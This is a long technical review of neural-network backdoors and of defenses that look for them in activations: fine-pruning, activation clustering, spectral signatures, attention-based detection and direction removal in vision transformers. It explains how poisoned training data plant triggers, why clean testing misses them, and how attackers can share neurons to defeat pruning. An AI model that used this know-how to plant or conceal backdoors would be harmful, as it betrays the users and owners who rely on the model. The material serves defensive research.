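# Pruning and activation-path defenses against neural network backdoors: do poisoned and clean inputs use different neurons?

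## Backdoors, neurons and the separation assumption

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small picture, a word, a noise pattern or some other feature the attacker chooses. On other inputs the network works as its owner expects. Researchers have proposed many defenses since the late 2010s, and one large family looks for the backdoor inside the network. These defenses assume that inputs with the trigger activate different neurons from ordinary inputs, or activate the same neurons differently. If this is right, a defender can delete the neurons responsible or recognise a suspicious input by the activity it causes.

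The usual example of a backdoor is the classifier for American road signs in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which reads a stop sign correctly until someone sticks a yellow Post-it note on it, and then reads it as a speed-limit sign. An attacker needs some control over training to create this backdoor. In the simplest case, the training set contains pictures of stop signs with the sticker, labelled "speed limit". Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, so the network learns to associate the sticker with the speed-limit label.

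Each of those pictures is a poisoned sample, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants. After training, a photograph with the sticker is a triggered input and a photograph without it is a clean input. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes clean-label attacks, which change only the pictures and leave their labels correct.

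The owner of a new classifier normally tests it on images that played no part in the training. Those images show road signs as they usually look, without the sticker, so the test never touches the hidden behaviour. Two standard measures make the gap plain. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target label. Then

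$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Only the second formula includes the trigger $T$, so a network can have high clean accuracy whatever its attack success rate, and the owner cannot compute the attack success rate without already knowing the trigger. Testing a few stickers does not help much, because the attacker can use a different kind of trigger. Gu and colleagues explicitly designed the attack to preserve a good test score, because a buyer would reject a network that fell below the agreed accuracy.

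An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, so there is no target label $t$ to count. For such attacks, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) used one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. This differs from the quantity measured for targeted attacks, although both are called attack success rate.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, computed to fool a network that may have been trained without tampering. Someone making an adversarial example has to find a weakness the network already has. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a backdoor attacker can choose any convenient trigger, but must first get access to the training data.

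### Neurons and activations

The networks in question are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before it and puts out a new list:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers that layer $i-1$ outputs, and $a_0$ is the network's input, such as the pixel values of an image. Layer $i$ multiplies this list by a table of weights $w_i$, adds the biases $b_i$, and applies a fixed function $\phi$ to each entry of the result. Training sets the weights and biases. Each entry of $a_i$ is the activation of one neuron for this input.

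Early work on backdoors most often uses ReLU (rectified linear unit) as $\phi$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active if its output is above zero and dormant if its output is zero. The same neuron may be dormant for one photograph and active for the next, so defenders average its activation over a collection of clean inputs and consider it dormant if the average is zero or near zero.

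In image networks, convolutional layers slide a small filter across the image and produce a grid of numbers, one for each position. Backdoor researchers usually count the whole grid, called an output channel, as a single neuron.

A trigger can activate a dormant neuron or raise the activation of one that is already active. Suppose an invented neuron receives two numbers from the previous layer: $r$, which is large when the picture contains a red octagon, and $s$, which is large when it contains a yellow square. The weights on $r$ and $s$ are 0 and 2, and the bias is −1. A clean stop sign with $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is dormant. Adding the yellow sticker raises $s$ to 0.9 and the activation to 0.8. If the weights are instead 1 and 2 and the bias is 0, the same two pictures give 1.1 and 2.7. The neuron is then active for both, and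 only its activation level distinguishes the triggered input from the clean one.

Pruning a neuron means removing it by setting its output to zero for every input. One can also prune single weights. Engineers pruned networks to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need well before anyone tried pruning against backdoors. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually in smaller steps than the original training, and here always on clean data. Liu and colleagues combined the two in fine-pruning, a defense that prunes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still uses fine-pruning as a point of comparison.

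A backdoor neuron is one whose removal weakens the backdoor much more than it harms clean accuracy. Some authors use the term more loosely for any neuron that responds strongly to the trigger, but the two definitions do not always cover the same neurons. For example, a network trained only on clean data may well contain a neuron that detects yellow squares, which would fire at a yellow square sticker used as a trigger without causing any wrong answer. Some defenses go beyond single neurons and analyze the activation path, the chain of active or influential neurons and weights that leads from an input to its output.

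### What the defender has to work with

Defenses differ in what they take the defender to possess, and most of the ones at issue here fit one of two situations.

In one setting, the defender has a finished model and a small clean dataset. For example, a company may have paid an outside service to train its classifier or downloaded one from a public repository. The attacker may have controlled the entire training process, including the weights. Liu and colleagues give the defender a held-out set of clean inputs that the attacker never had. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that the defender can read the model's parameters and has a small reference set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical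 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also assumes access to the parameters, but not to the training data or the trigger. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) addresses a stricter setting in which the defender has no data, which rules out the basic step of recording activations on real clean inputs.

In the other situation, the defender holds a training set that may be poisoned. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider a user who trains a network on data from an outside source. Chen and colleagues consider crowdsourced labels and customer data, where an attacker can alter some samples but cannot interfere with the training run or the final model. This defender can train a network on all the data, record each sample's activations, remove the suspicious samples and train again. The defender can also change the training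 itself. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, do this for a defender who does not know whether the data are poisoned and has no extra clean samples for comparison.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly distinguishes sanitizing training data from inspecting or repairing a trained model. For activation-based defenses, the important difference is which inputs the defender can run through the network. A defender with a finished model can measure clean activations but has no triggered inputs to compare them with. If the defender has the poisoned training set instead, it includes triggered samples mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones, but the defender doesn't know which samples are triggered or whether any are.

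Even the small clean dataset costs money, because people have to check it. According to *SAGE* (2026), defenses that compare new data with a presumed-clean set can also fail when a few poisoned samples have slipped into that set.

### Three versions of the separation assumption

In training, the sticker is a feature that predicts a label, just as the red octagon is. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data without further assumptions about the attack. A defender therefore has to assume something about how backdoors differ from natural features. The defenses in this report rely on the separation assumption, which is that triggered and clean inputs can be told apart by their effects inside the network. Researchers have meant at least three different things by this.

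The separate-neuron version holds that triggered inputs activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network which learns a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies neurons the ordinary task leaves idle. If so, a defender can find these neurons using only clean data, and pruning them should reduce clean accuracy only slightly because they do nothing on clean inputs. But pruning removes the backdoor only if the neurons that fire at the trigger also produce the wrong output. A neuron that detects a yellow-square trigger but doesn't contribute to the wrong output would satisfy the separate-neuron version, yet pruning it would leave the backdoor working.

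According to the different-strength version, triggered inputs use the same neurons as clean inputs but drive them to unusual levels. Liu and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. A ReLU neuron can put out any number from zero upwards, so a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires, and it can also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs normally activate. Iwahana and colleagues work with a quantity that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, the trigger-activated change. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ it is

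$$\mathrm{TAC}_{l,i} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f_{l,i}(x+\delta) - f_{l,i}(x)\right],$$

where $f_{l,i}(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$, $\delta$ is the trigger, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over inputs. In the invented example above, the neuron that went from 1.1 to 2.7 has a change of 1.6 on that one picture. A suppressed neuron would have a negative change. The formula covers separate neurons too, as the case in which the subtracted term is zero.

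If the different-strength version is true, a defender can score the neurons and then prune or retrain those with the highest scores. But the formula contains $\delta$, and a defender with a finished model does not know the trigger, so they cannot compute the change directly. They have to use a proxy that needs only clean data or the weights, and the quality of the defense depends on how closely that proxy tracks the actual change.

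The separate-cluster version claims that triggered inputs form a distinct group when all the neurons of a layer are considered together. The activations of a layer with 400 neurons form an activation vector, a list of 400 numbers that can be treated as a point in a space of 400 dimensions. Chen and colleagues gave the intuition with the traffic signs. The network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. The first has the features of a speed-limit sign, while the second has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. This difference should be visible in the activations even though the output is the same. Tran and colleagues described the inputs under a single label as two populations, which a defender can separate if their averages are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each.

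This version lets a defender filter inputs without knowing which neurons matter. Someone with a suspect training set can remove the smaller group and retrain. Someone running a finished model can record where clean inputs usually fall and reject new inputs that fall elsewhere, which leaves the backdoor in place but makes it harder to use.

The separate-cluster version of the assumption can hold even when the separate-neuron version fails. Suppose that on clean inputs each activation in the layer of 400 neurons varies with standard deviation σ, independently of the rest, and that the trigger raises every activation by 0.2σ. This shift is small compared with each neuron's ordinary variation, so scoring the neurons one at a time would reveal little. Along the direction of the shift, however, the changes add up to √400 × 0.2σ = 4σ, while the standard deviation of clean inputs is still only σ,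 so poisoned and clean inputs form separate clusters.

Suppose instead that the trigger switches on one extra neuron, silent on all clean inputs, at a level of 3σ, and leaves the other 400 unchanged. The separate-neuron version of the assumption is then exactly true. But two clean inputs in this layer are typically about 28.3σ apart, and the extra neuron increases the distance between a clean and a triggered input only to about 28.4σ. A clustering method that compares distances would probably put them all in one group. Real neurons are not independent of each other, so these figures are not estimates for any actual network.

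Zhu and colleagues describe something like the single-neuron case in image classifiers trained from scratch. They say a few neurons are enough to connect the trigger with the target label, even though poisoned and clean samples are entangled in the network's feature space. This matches the single-neuron case only loosely, because those few neurons may not be dormant on clean inputs. Whether poisoned and clean inputs use different neurons can also vary between layers of the same network, because each version of the separation assumption is about the activations of a particular layer.

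## Why a trigger can get its own neurons, and what measurements show

Training does not require a network to handle the trigger separately from ordinary features. To explain why it might do so anyway, Gu and colleagues imagined the backdoor an attacker would build if free to design the whole network. Two digit classifiers run side by side, one giving the normal labels and the other giving the attacker's. A third network detects the trigger and selects the attacker's labels when it is present and the normal labels otherwise. A defender could disable this backdoor by removing the detector.

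In practice the customer specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to get the same behaviour out of an ordinary network by poisoning its training data. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that this works on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one attack, they trained the network to classify each triggered digit as the next digit up. It failed on only 0.56% of triggered images and misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. So one network can both classify clean digits and respond to the trigger, but we can't tell from these error rates whether it contains anything like the separate detector.

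### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, gave the spare-capacity idea of Liu and colleagues a precise definition for classifiers with two labels. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ the family of classifiers that training can choose from. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. Whatever label $b_i = \pm 1$ one assigns to each set, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

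$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)] = 1.$$

In other words, the classifier can give arbitrary answers on these sets without making any mistakes on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum proved that if the sets are those an attacker can reach by adding a trigger, a capacity of at least one makes a backdoor attack possible and a capacity of zero rules it out. They assume that the learner picks a classifier with the lowest training error and that the trigger never changes an input's true label. The number of poisoned samples needed does not grow with the clean training set, so they can be a vanishingly small share of the data.

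A small linear classifier shows how a trigger can use spare capacity. Suppose every input is a pair $(u, v)$. On ordinary inputs, $u$ lies between −1 and 1, $v$ is always 0, and the correct label is the sign of $u$. A classifier that outputs the sign of $u + 2v$ makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, because the $2v$ term is always 0. A trigger that sets $v$ to 1 in effect activates a neuron that is dormant on ordinary inputs, and this makes every answer positive. For example, the sum for an input with $u = -0.8$ rises from −0.8 to 1.2.

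However, the spare capacity may not correspond to a single neuron. Suppose the network computes $p = u + v$ and $q = u - v$ instead of $u$ and $v$. On clean inputs $v = 0$, so $p$ and $q$ both equal $u$ and carry the ordinary signal. The backdoor still works, since $u + 2v = (3p - q)/2$, but a defender looking for a value that stays at zero on clean data won't find one.

Manoj and Blum also give two examples in which ordinary data cover the whole input space. The capacity is still positive in one and is zero in the other, which is linear. Their theorems explain how a backdoor can coexist with perfect clean accuracy. But they concern which functions a family of classifiers can compute, and a network can compute the same function with separate neurons or shared ones.

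### Why training picks up the trigger so quickly

Spare capacity matters only if training uses it for the trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how fast this happens. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, poisoned 10% of the training images with each of nine attacks, and trained a convolutional network on each version. They plotted the training loss separately for clean and poisoned samples. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label in the training set, so a low loss on mislabelled poisoned samples means the network already outputs the attacker's chosen label.

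For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six attacks, the poisoned-sample loss was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for SIG, a clean-label attack with a wave pattern as its trigger, and for FC and LBA, which work through the network's internal features.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the trigger is to learn. Photographs of frogs vary a lot, and some are hard to recognise, so the network needs many epochs to get them right. A typical trigger looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label. They argue that attackers can't easily switch to a trigger that is harder to learn, because it would work less well or require more poisoned samples. In their tests, the loss fell faster for attacks with a higher success rate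 and when they raised the share of poisoned samples.

Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization, an older defense described by Manoj and Blum, assumes instead that the samples with the lowest loss are clean, and repeatedly keeps those. Li and colleagues mention an early study that found networks more accurate on clean samples at the start of training, but object that it covered only simple BadNets attacks. That can't fully explain the finding, because BadNets is one of their own nine attacks and showed the same fast drop in loss as the others.

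They also turned the difference into a training method for a defender who holds a possibly poisoned dataset. It isn't enough to throw out the samples with a low loss after a few epochs. The curves are averages, and some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point. Since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples, missing a few can be fatal. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too. The method therefore widens the gap by minimising

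$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\right]$$

in the early part of training, where $\ell$ is the loss on one sample and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. When the loss on a sample drops below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean samples near the threshold, while the network learns many poisoned samples so fast that their loss falls well below it. The defender then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, the network minimises the loss on the other 99% and maximises it on the isolated samples, which breaks the connection between the trigger and the label. Li and colleagues report that the attack success rate ended close to random guessing across ten attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy as training on clean data. Isolating 1% was enough even with half of the training data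 poisoned.

None of this shows where in the network the backdoor is, because the loss depends only on the output. A network could learn the trigger within two epochs using neurons that it also uses to recognize frogs. If it learns the trigger before it has good detectors for frogs and ships, the trigger may well get its own neurons, but checking this requires examining the neurons themselves.

### Neurons that fire with the trigger

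Gu and colleagues did this first for their MNIST networks. They drew the weights of each of the 16 first-layer filters as a small picture. Some filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, which was a single bright pixel in one network and a small pattern of bright pixels in another. Both triggers sat in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all clean images. This resembles the linear example with $v$, where the trigger occupies a part of the input that ordinary data never use. But a filter slides over the whole image, including the strokes of a clean digit, and a picture of its weights doesn't show how strongly it responds to them.

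The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its early layers. Its photographs come from a camera mounted on a car, so the signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues suggested that the network builds up its sticker detector over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour. They averaged the last convolutional layer's activations over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons were active with the sticker and inactive without it, while the other neurons hardly changed.

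The effect also survived when the network was adapted to a new task. A user who wants to recognise Swedish signs can keep the convolutional layers of the American network and retrain only the later layers on clean Swedish images. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted the same way, went from 72.7% to 70.2%, so covering part of the sign with a sticker explains only a small part of the drop. The three groups of neurons still fired at the sticker, and although the new layers were trained without stickers, the signal from the old layers was enough to disrupt them.

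In 2018 Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in two other networks, one that identified faces and had a particular pair of sunglasses as its trigger, and one that recognised spoken digits and had a noise pattern as its trigger. A plot of average activations in the face network's last convolutional layer shows neurons that are barely active for ordinary faces but clearly active for faces with the sunglasses.

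These comparisons use averages, which can hide the fact that some clean inputs activate the same neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for every triggered image and for one clean image in fifty, perhaps because there is a yellow advertisement behind the sign, and 0 for the rest. Its average on clean images is 0.04, so it looks dormant on a plot. Pruning it might reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but a defender who rejected every input that activates it would reject 2% of clean inputs. Gu and colleagues wrote that their neurons fire if and only if the sticker is present. That claim covers every image, but the averages show only that the neurons are much more active with the sticker.

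Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, looked at the distribution of each neuron's activations as well as the average. Their agent learned by trial and error to cross a river of lava on a grid and reach a goal square. The trigger is a cross made of lava squares, which causes the agent to walk into the lava. Lava is a normal part of this game, so the trigger contains no foreign object that a filter could remove from the input. In a separate experiment on the video game Breakout, an existing method for cleaning the input failed against a trigger that looked like a missing tile.

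Vyas and colleagues recorded the 256 neurons of the network that chooses the agent's actions, in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. For each neuron they used a Mann-Whitney U-test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in the other. The difference was significant for some neurons but not others, and some of the significant differences were slight. At their threshold of p < 0.05, 256 tests would produce about 13 significant results by chance alone. I think the choice of comparison is a bigger problem.

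 A lava cross and a goal square look different, so an agent without a backdoor might also respond to them with different neurons.

They then built a simple detector from the normal range of the neurons' activations over 10,000 clean episodes. It flagged an episode if too many activations fell outside that range. The best version used the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms on 3% of the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94. The area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance over all alarm thresholds (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.98 in their results but 0.96 in their introduction.

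These scores look better than a user could expect in practice, for two reasons. First, the best version was chosen from nine ranges and 80 alarm thresholds, and a defender could not make that choice without triggered episodes. Second, triggers would be rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the same error rates would produce more than 30 false alarms for each trigger caught.

### Newer vision models

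Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, several attention heads move information between patches, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each patch separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to these lists, which together make up the residual stream. Many of these models also have a summary token, an extra list that collects information about the whole image for the final answer.

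In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They split its representation of an image into the contributions of individual attention heads and MLPs. Small local triggers mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer, while triggers that cover the whole image mainly affected MLPs across several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their usual roles, such as representing colour or location. A defender who checked only the attention heads would therefore miss the main effect of many whole-image triggers.

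Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, examined where the heads direct their attention. They tested DeiT classifiers, CLIP, and the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that produces text about images. On a clean image, different heads attend to different regions. A patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the patch. A blended trigger, which is a faint pattern over the whole image, affects the heads unevenly, so that some spread their attention over almost all the patches and others concentrate on a few. For a layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, they measure the two effects by

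$$c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h<h'} \cos\left(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\right), \qquad v^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{Var}_h\left(\mathcal{H}^{(\ell,h)}\right).$$

Here $a^{(\ell,h)}$ is the share of the summary token's attention that head $h$ gives to each patch, and $\mathcal{H}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the entropy of these shares, which is higher when attention is more spread out. The first score rises when the heads attend to the same patches, and the second rises when attention is much more concentrated in some heads than in others. Huang and colleagues take the highest value of each score over all layers and flag an image if either is more than three standard deviations above its mean on 64 to 128 clean images. Against BadCLIP, an attack with a patch trigger, this method caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones.

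The heads in this experiment also process clean images, and the trigger changes where they attend. This fits the different-strength version of the separation assumption better than the separate-neuron version, and gives little reason to expect removing a few heads to remove the backdoor. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that some heads in CLIP keep their usual roles, because He and colleagues measured what each head contributes to the final representation, while Huang and colleagues measured where each head attends, in whichever layer shows the strongest effect.

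As in the traffic-sign network, the separation can depend on depth. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), a study of robot controllers, found that a vision transformer's attention maps for clean and triggered inputs were very similar in the shallow layers and diverged mostly in the deeper ones. Researchers have also started to look for backdoor neurons outside classifiers and controllers. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, finds candidates by comparing the size of each neuron's activations on clean and triggered inputs.

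### Does the backdoor depend on these neurons?

To find out whether a neuron that fires at the trigger also affects the output, researchers have to change the neuron and see whether the output changes. The pictures of MNIST filters, the activation plots, the tests on the lava agent and the attention maps are all observations, so they do not show whether the neuron has this effect.

Gu and colleagues amplified the three groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network and then adapted the network to Swedish signs as before. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 49.7% with tenfold amplification and to 30.8% with hundredfold amplification, so these neurons do influence the network's output. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 71.3% and then 59.4%. If the neurons had been completely inactive without the sticker, amplifying them should have made little difference to clean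 accuracy. The decline suggests that some clean signs activate them slightly, or come close to it, which the averages would not reveal.

Amplification shows that a neuron contributes to the backdoor, but the backdoor might still work without it if other neurons carry the same signal. Removing neurons is a better test of whether the backdoor needs them. In an early experiment in 2018, Liu and colleagues pruned the neurons least active on clean inputs in face, speech and traffic-sign networks, which sharply reduced the attack success rate. They had to prune more than two thirds of the layer's neurons, so the result shows that the backdoor depended on some neurons in this group but doesn't identify which ones.

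For vision transformers, the clearest causal evidence comes from Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They used public backdoored models trained on three image datasets, with attacks ranging from small patches to barely visible distortions. For each layer $l$ they took $n$ images with and without the trigger and calculated the average difference in activations:

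$$r^l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

Here $x^l$ is the list of activations for the clean image and $x_t^l$ the list for the same image with the trigger. This is the trigger-activated change from the previous section, calculated for all the neurons of a layer at once, and it gives a direction in the space of activations. They chose the direction from one layer and removed it from all the weights that write to the residual stream:

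$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T} W,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length one. After this change, the attention heads and MLPs can no longer add anything to the residual stream along $\hat{r}$.

Repair reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% across 33 models in which the attack had worked at least 90% of the time. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The success rate fell below 5% for every attack except a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. The repaired models labeled 64.7% of triggered images correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between this figure and clean accuracy to the trigger, which distorts the image.

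They also changed the activations at run time, without changing the weights. Adding the direction to the activations of all patches in clean images sent 93.7% of those images to the target label on average. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%. When they changed only the summary token, both effects were weaker, at 67.6% and 21.3%.

This is strong evidence for separation between directions rather than between neurons. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in the residual stream need not line up with single neurons, as in the example with $p$ and $q$. When they don't, pruning neurons one at a time could damage clean accuracy before it removes the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues also note that defenses that work on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers, but their experiment doesn't establish that this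 mismatch between features and neurons is the reason.

The right layer to examine also varies with the trigger. In most of the models, the trigger signal appeared in the summary token within just two or three layers. It appeared in earlier layers for subtle distortions spread over the image than for fixed patches and patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect such distortions in each patch separately, while for a fixed pattern it must find different things in different places. For the same attack, the signal appeared at similar layers across datasets and poisoning rates.

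Like the trigger-activated change, $r^l$ can only be calculated with the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues do not present the method as a defense.

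## Fine-pruning: removing quiet neurons and retraining the rest

A defender with a finished model and some clean inputs, but not the trigger, can still see which neurons stay quiet on those inputs. Liu and colleagues' 2018 defense uses this information and relies on the separate-neuron version of the separation assumption.

### Pruning from the quietest neuron up

The pruning defense needs only clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the ability to run the network. For each neuron $j$ in the last convolutional layer, the defender computes the mean activation

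$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_j(x_i)$$

and then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the neurons by $\bar{a}_j$, lowest first.
2. Prune the neuron at the top of the list.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Go on to the next neuron, and stop when clean accuracy falls below a limit fixed in advance.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more than removing one from an earlier layer.

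The Fine-Pruning paper reports three rough phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and cutting them changes nothing. The next respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, pruning reaches neurons that the ordinary task uses, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

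The ranking doesn't guarantee this order. A neuron that never fires and a neuron that fires only at the trigger both average zero activation on clean inputs, so the defender has no reason to prune one before the other. In the experiments, the backdoor survived until late in the pruning and then collapsed. The backdoor neurons may have fired slightly on clean inputs and therefore been pruned after the dead ones, or there may have been enough of them for the backdoor to keep working after the first few were pruned.

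The attack success rate collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. In a layer of 256 neurons, the size used in the speech network, that would be about 174 to 210 neurons. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. By then, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

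A real defender can't measure the attack success rate, so they don't know whether they have pruned enough to make it collapse. They can only prune as far as clean accuracy allows.

### A backdoor with three neurons

A toy network shows why pruning can work, and why fine-tuning on clean data might not. It has two inputs. The first, $s$, is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The second, $t$, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Three neurons feed a score:

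$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1), \quad z = h_1 - h_2 - 4h_3.$$

The network answers A if $z$ is positive and B otherwise.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $z$ | Answer | Answer after pruning $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A | A |
| Clean, class B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | B | B |
| Triggered, class A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | B | A |
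| Triggered, class B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 | B | B |

The target label is B. If half of the clean inputs belong to each class, $h_1$ and $h_2$ have a mean activation of 0.5 and $h_3$ has a mean of 0, so the defender prunes $h_3$ first. This removes the backdoor without changing the answer for any clean input.

Suppose the defender fine-tunes on clean data instead. Write the backdoor neuron as $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(ut + b)$ and its contribution to the score as $w h_3$, with $u = 2$, $b = -1$ and $w = -4$. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss on one input, the gradients, which give the direction and size of each weight's update, are

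$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \ell'(z)\, h_3, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = \ell'(z)\, w\, \mathrm{ReLU}'(ut+b)\, t, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \ell'(z)\, w\, \mathrm{ReLU}'(ut+b).$$

On a clean input, $t = 0$ and $h_3 = 0$. The sum inside the ReLU is −1, where the slope $\mathrm{ReLU}'$ is zero. The gradients for $u$, $b$ and $w$ are therefore all zero. Each training step changes a parameter in proportion to its gradient, so these three never change, however long the defender trains.

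Liu and colleagues used this zero-gradient argument to explain why fine-tuning alone is unreliable and why pruning complements it. The neurons that clean training can't update are the ones with the lowest activations on clean inputs, and the defender prunes those first.

### When clean inputs use the same neurons

Liu and colleagues also showed that a trainer who expects pruning can place the clean and backdoor behaviours on the same neurons. When they pruned a face network with such a backdoor, clean accuracy dropped below 23% before the attack success rate fell. For speech, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

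Fine-tuning has a better chance here because neurons that serve both behaviours fire on clean inputs, so their gradients are not zero and clean training changes their weights. Fine-pruning therefore fine-tunes the network after pruning it, which also recovers accuracy lost in the pruning.

But changing a neuron's weights doesn't necessarily remove its response to the trigger. Suppose the toy network has no $h_3$ and its second neuron is $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s + 4t)$, with $z = h_1 - h_2$. The network still classifies clean inputs as before, but a triggered input from class A gives $h_2 = 3$ and $z = -2$, so the network classifies it as B. The second neuron fires on every clean input from class B, and fine-tuning updates it. However, the gradient for its weight on $t$ contains $t$ as a factor, and $t$ is 0 in all the clean data, so that weight stays at 4 while the other weights change.

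In a real network, the trigger reaches the neuron through edges, colours and textures that clean images also contain, so fine-tuning will usually disturb the response to some extent. This disturbance is a side effect, because clean data contain no example in which responding to the trigger is a mistake.

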